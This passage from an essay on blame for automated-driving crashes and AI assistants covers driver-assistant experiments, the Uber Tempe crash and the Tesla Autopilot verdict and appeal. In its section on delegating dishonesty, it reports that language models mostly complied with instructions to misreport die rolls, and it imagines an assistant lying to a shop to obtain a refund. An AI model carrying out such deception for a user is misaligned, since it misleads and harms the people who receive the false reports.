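In other studies, the person does all the driving and the machine only advises. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked 746 people about a driver at a junction in poor visibility, where an approaching car had right of way. The driver's AI assistant was either inactive or warned of the danger, by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Participants rated responsibility from −100 to 100.

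After a crash, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible if the assistant had been active, and the assistant 47 points more responsible. They still rated the driver 68 points higher than the assistant. If the driver avoided the crash, the assistant got about as much credit as the driver. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference.

The researchers then gave 194 other people the same story about a crash, but without calling the warning system AI. The system's rating didn't rise when it was active. The driver's rating still fell by 17 points, though the change wasn't significant in their model. The AI label therefore clearly affected how people judged the system, but it is less certain that it affected how they judged the driver.

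In these results, people held the human somewhat less responsible when the AI was active, which doesn't fully fit the idea that people always protect the machine. As in Awad's studies, they still blamed the human most after a crash. The assistant got half the credit for a near miss but much less of the blame for a collision, which is convenient for the company behind it.

Most participants also described the AI assistant as a tool, even while they held it responsible. Some may have been thinking of the company behind it. In the studies by Awad and colleagues, people gave similar ratings to the car and to the company that made it.

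### Cheating through a machine

So far, the human in the loop has seemed to get more blame than she deserves. But people can also use a machine to do things they wouldn't do themselves. Nils Köbis and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025).

In the basic task, people reported the result of a die roll and earned more money for higher numbers. When people reported the numbers themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. Others delegated the reporting to software, and their honesty depended on the interface.

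- Some wrote explicit rules, such as which number to report after rolling a two. About three-quarters of them stayed honest.
- Some chose a set of example reports for the software to learn from, and about half stayed honest.
- Some set a dial between accuracy and profit. Only around one in seven chose full accuracy.

A person who cheats by giving the software explicit rules has to write down the lie, but with the dial she only has to indicate that she wants more profit, and the software works out the rest. The researchers also had people give written instructions to human helpers and to language models. The human helpers often refused to cheat, while the models mostly complied. Forbidding the specific kind of cheating reduced it in the models more than a general reminder to be ethical did.

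The sums were small and the cheating had no visible victim, so the percentages may not hold for more serious lies. But personal assistants with access to email and money have similar interfaces. A man who wouldn't write to a shop that his parcel never arrived might tell his assistant to "get the refund, whatever it takes". If the assistant tells the shop that lie, never asking for it doesn't excuse him, because he could easily have foreseen it. The human in the loop here has more control than the assistant's conversation with the shop suggests. The company shares the blame if it offers such instructions without telling the assistant not to lie, especially now that it can read about the experiment.

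### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Video from inside the car shows her looking down, then looking up and gasping.

American television showed the clip repeatedly. According to Elish, Tempe's police chief told a reporter within days that Uber would probably not be at fault, but did not rule out charges against the driver.

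In its final report, published in November 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. The board also listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment, poor oversight of its safety drivers and failure to deal with their complacency, and it traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, with drugs in her system, and Arizona's weak supervision of automated vehicle tests.

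The full details are worse for Uber. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it never correctly predicted her path because its designers hadn't provided for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. It recognised the emergency with 1.2 seconds left but held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to prevent needless stops. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Several months earlier, it had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

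Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family less than two weeks after the crash, and in 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. In 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. The police said she had been streaming a television programme on her phone, while her lawyers said she was only listening to it and had been checking messages on a work device. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

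Uber paid Vasquez to watch the road, and she knew that the car was experimental. If she was watching a programme, she deserves serious blame, and even reading work messages would have been careless. The safety board doesn't decide guilt, so its findings don't prove that Uber committed a crime. A company is also harder to convict than one person on video, because responsibility within it is spread across many people.

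But Vasquez had only a few seconds to react, while the people who decided to delay the braking and take the second person out of the car had months to think about it. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. The case fits Elish's description of a moral crumple zone well if the term can include an operator who, like Vasquez, was partly to blame.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A Miami jury divided the blame differently in a case about a car Tesla had sold to an ordinary driver. 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) describes the crash in Florida on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had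 his foot on the accelerator, which Tesla says overrode Autopilot. He settled with the victims separately.

In August 2025, the federal jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla therefore owes about $243 million, although the jury found the driver more responsible.

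Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, arguing that the recklessness of the driver, McGee, caused the crash, not a defect in the car (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims' side answers that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude both that defects led to the crash and that Tesla had misled McGee about how safe Autopilot was (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

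A trade association of manufacturers, one of several outside groups to weigh in, says the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). That objection would be strong if the jury had blamed Tesla only for not stopping a reckless man, but it is much weaker if Tesla's claims about Autopilot encouraged him to take his eyes off the road.

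Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce say the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang's *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability gives companies a reason to invent safer products (Curley's *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both groups have an obvious interest in the result, and neither prediction helps the court decide whether this car was defective.

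The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They say Florida law sets that limit and the trial court should have applied it. If the limit is three times Tesla's own share of the compensation, the punitive damages fall to about $129 million and the total to about $172 million. If it is three times the full compensation, the $200 million in punitive damages is already well below the limit.

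The appeal was still pending on 9 November 2026, when Curley reported Tesla's latest request. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems stalled in committee in March, but its sponsor can introduce it again.

One verdict can't refute the worry that juries are too lenient with carmakers. Many similar claims end in settlements the public never sees, and a jury that hears weeks of evidence about a company's design and advertising knows far more than someone who reads a paragraph online. Still, that difference is encouraging, because Elish's Therac-25 example and this trial both suggest that people look beyond the nearest human when shown what the company did.

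### What a designer can learn from common blame

These experiments don't show whom people *ought* to blame. If the mower's owner couldn't have prevented an injury, that remains true even if 90 per cent of participants blame her for it. Participants may have a good reason for blaming someone, such as that a driver who agrees to supervise takes on a duty. In that case the reason supports the blame, and the number of people who accept it adds little.

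The experiments are more useful for predicting whom people will blame. A company that adds an approval button or an instruction to supervise can expect many people to blame the user when the user and the device both fail. The user may also blame herself. Elish warns that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. If the mower's owner is ashamed of having tapped yes without looking, she may never report the injury, and the company won't learn that its camera mistakes arms for grass.

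This gives a company another reason to test, as Green proposes, whether involving a person does any good. The company can fairly ask for the owner's approval if she looks at the lawn first and that makes it safer. But if its own tests show that owners always tap yes, and it keeps the button because it will look good in court, it is using its customers to protect itself from blame.

The device's records also affect who is blamed. A log that reads "run approved by owner, 14:02" makes her look guilty. It should also show what picture she saw, whether the child was visible in it and how many seconds she had to decide, so that an investigator can tell whether she was careless or had no chance to notice the child. The same record would count against her if she had plenty of time and ignored the child.

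### The driver who looks away

Some people will find all this too generous to drivers. A driver who looks away from the road at a phone knows that it is dangerous, and she would be at fault in any car. Distraction also seems to be common in these crashes. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* examined press reports from 2015 to August 2025. Distracted driving was a factor in 28.7 per cent of the crashes involving cars with low-level automation, and in 9.8 per cent of the others.

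Journalists may look harder for a distracted driver when the car has an assistance system, and the drivers of such cars were also more often speeding or tired. Even if the figures are accurate, they may mean that careless people cause most of these crashes, or that the systems make ordinary people careless, which is what one would expect from the month-long studies of drivers.

The objection is right about McGee, and about Vasquez if she was watching her phone. Each chose to do something other than watch the road, and the car's design doesn't make that acceptable. The objection doesn't apply to a driver whose mind wanders on an empty motorway, or to an attentive driver who gets two seconds' notice from the car. A fair judge should distinguish these drivers from one who was reading the news, though Beckers's participants hardly did.

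Even where the objection is right, it settles only the driver's share of the blame. Suppose two drivers each look for a dropped phone for five seconds and kill a pedestrian. The first driver's car had sounded an alarm after two seconds and begun to slow down, and its maker had never suggested that it could drive itself. The second driver's car did nothing, and its maker had advertised it with a film of a man who kept his hands in his lap. The drivers are about equally careless, though the second had some reason to trust the car. The second company is far more to blame than the first, and the driver's carelessness doesn't reduce that blame.
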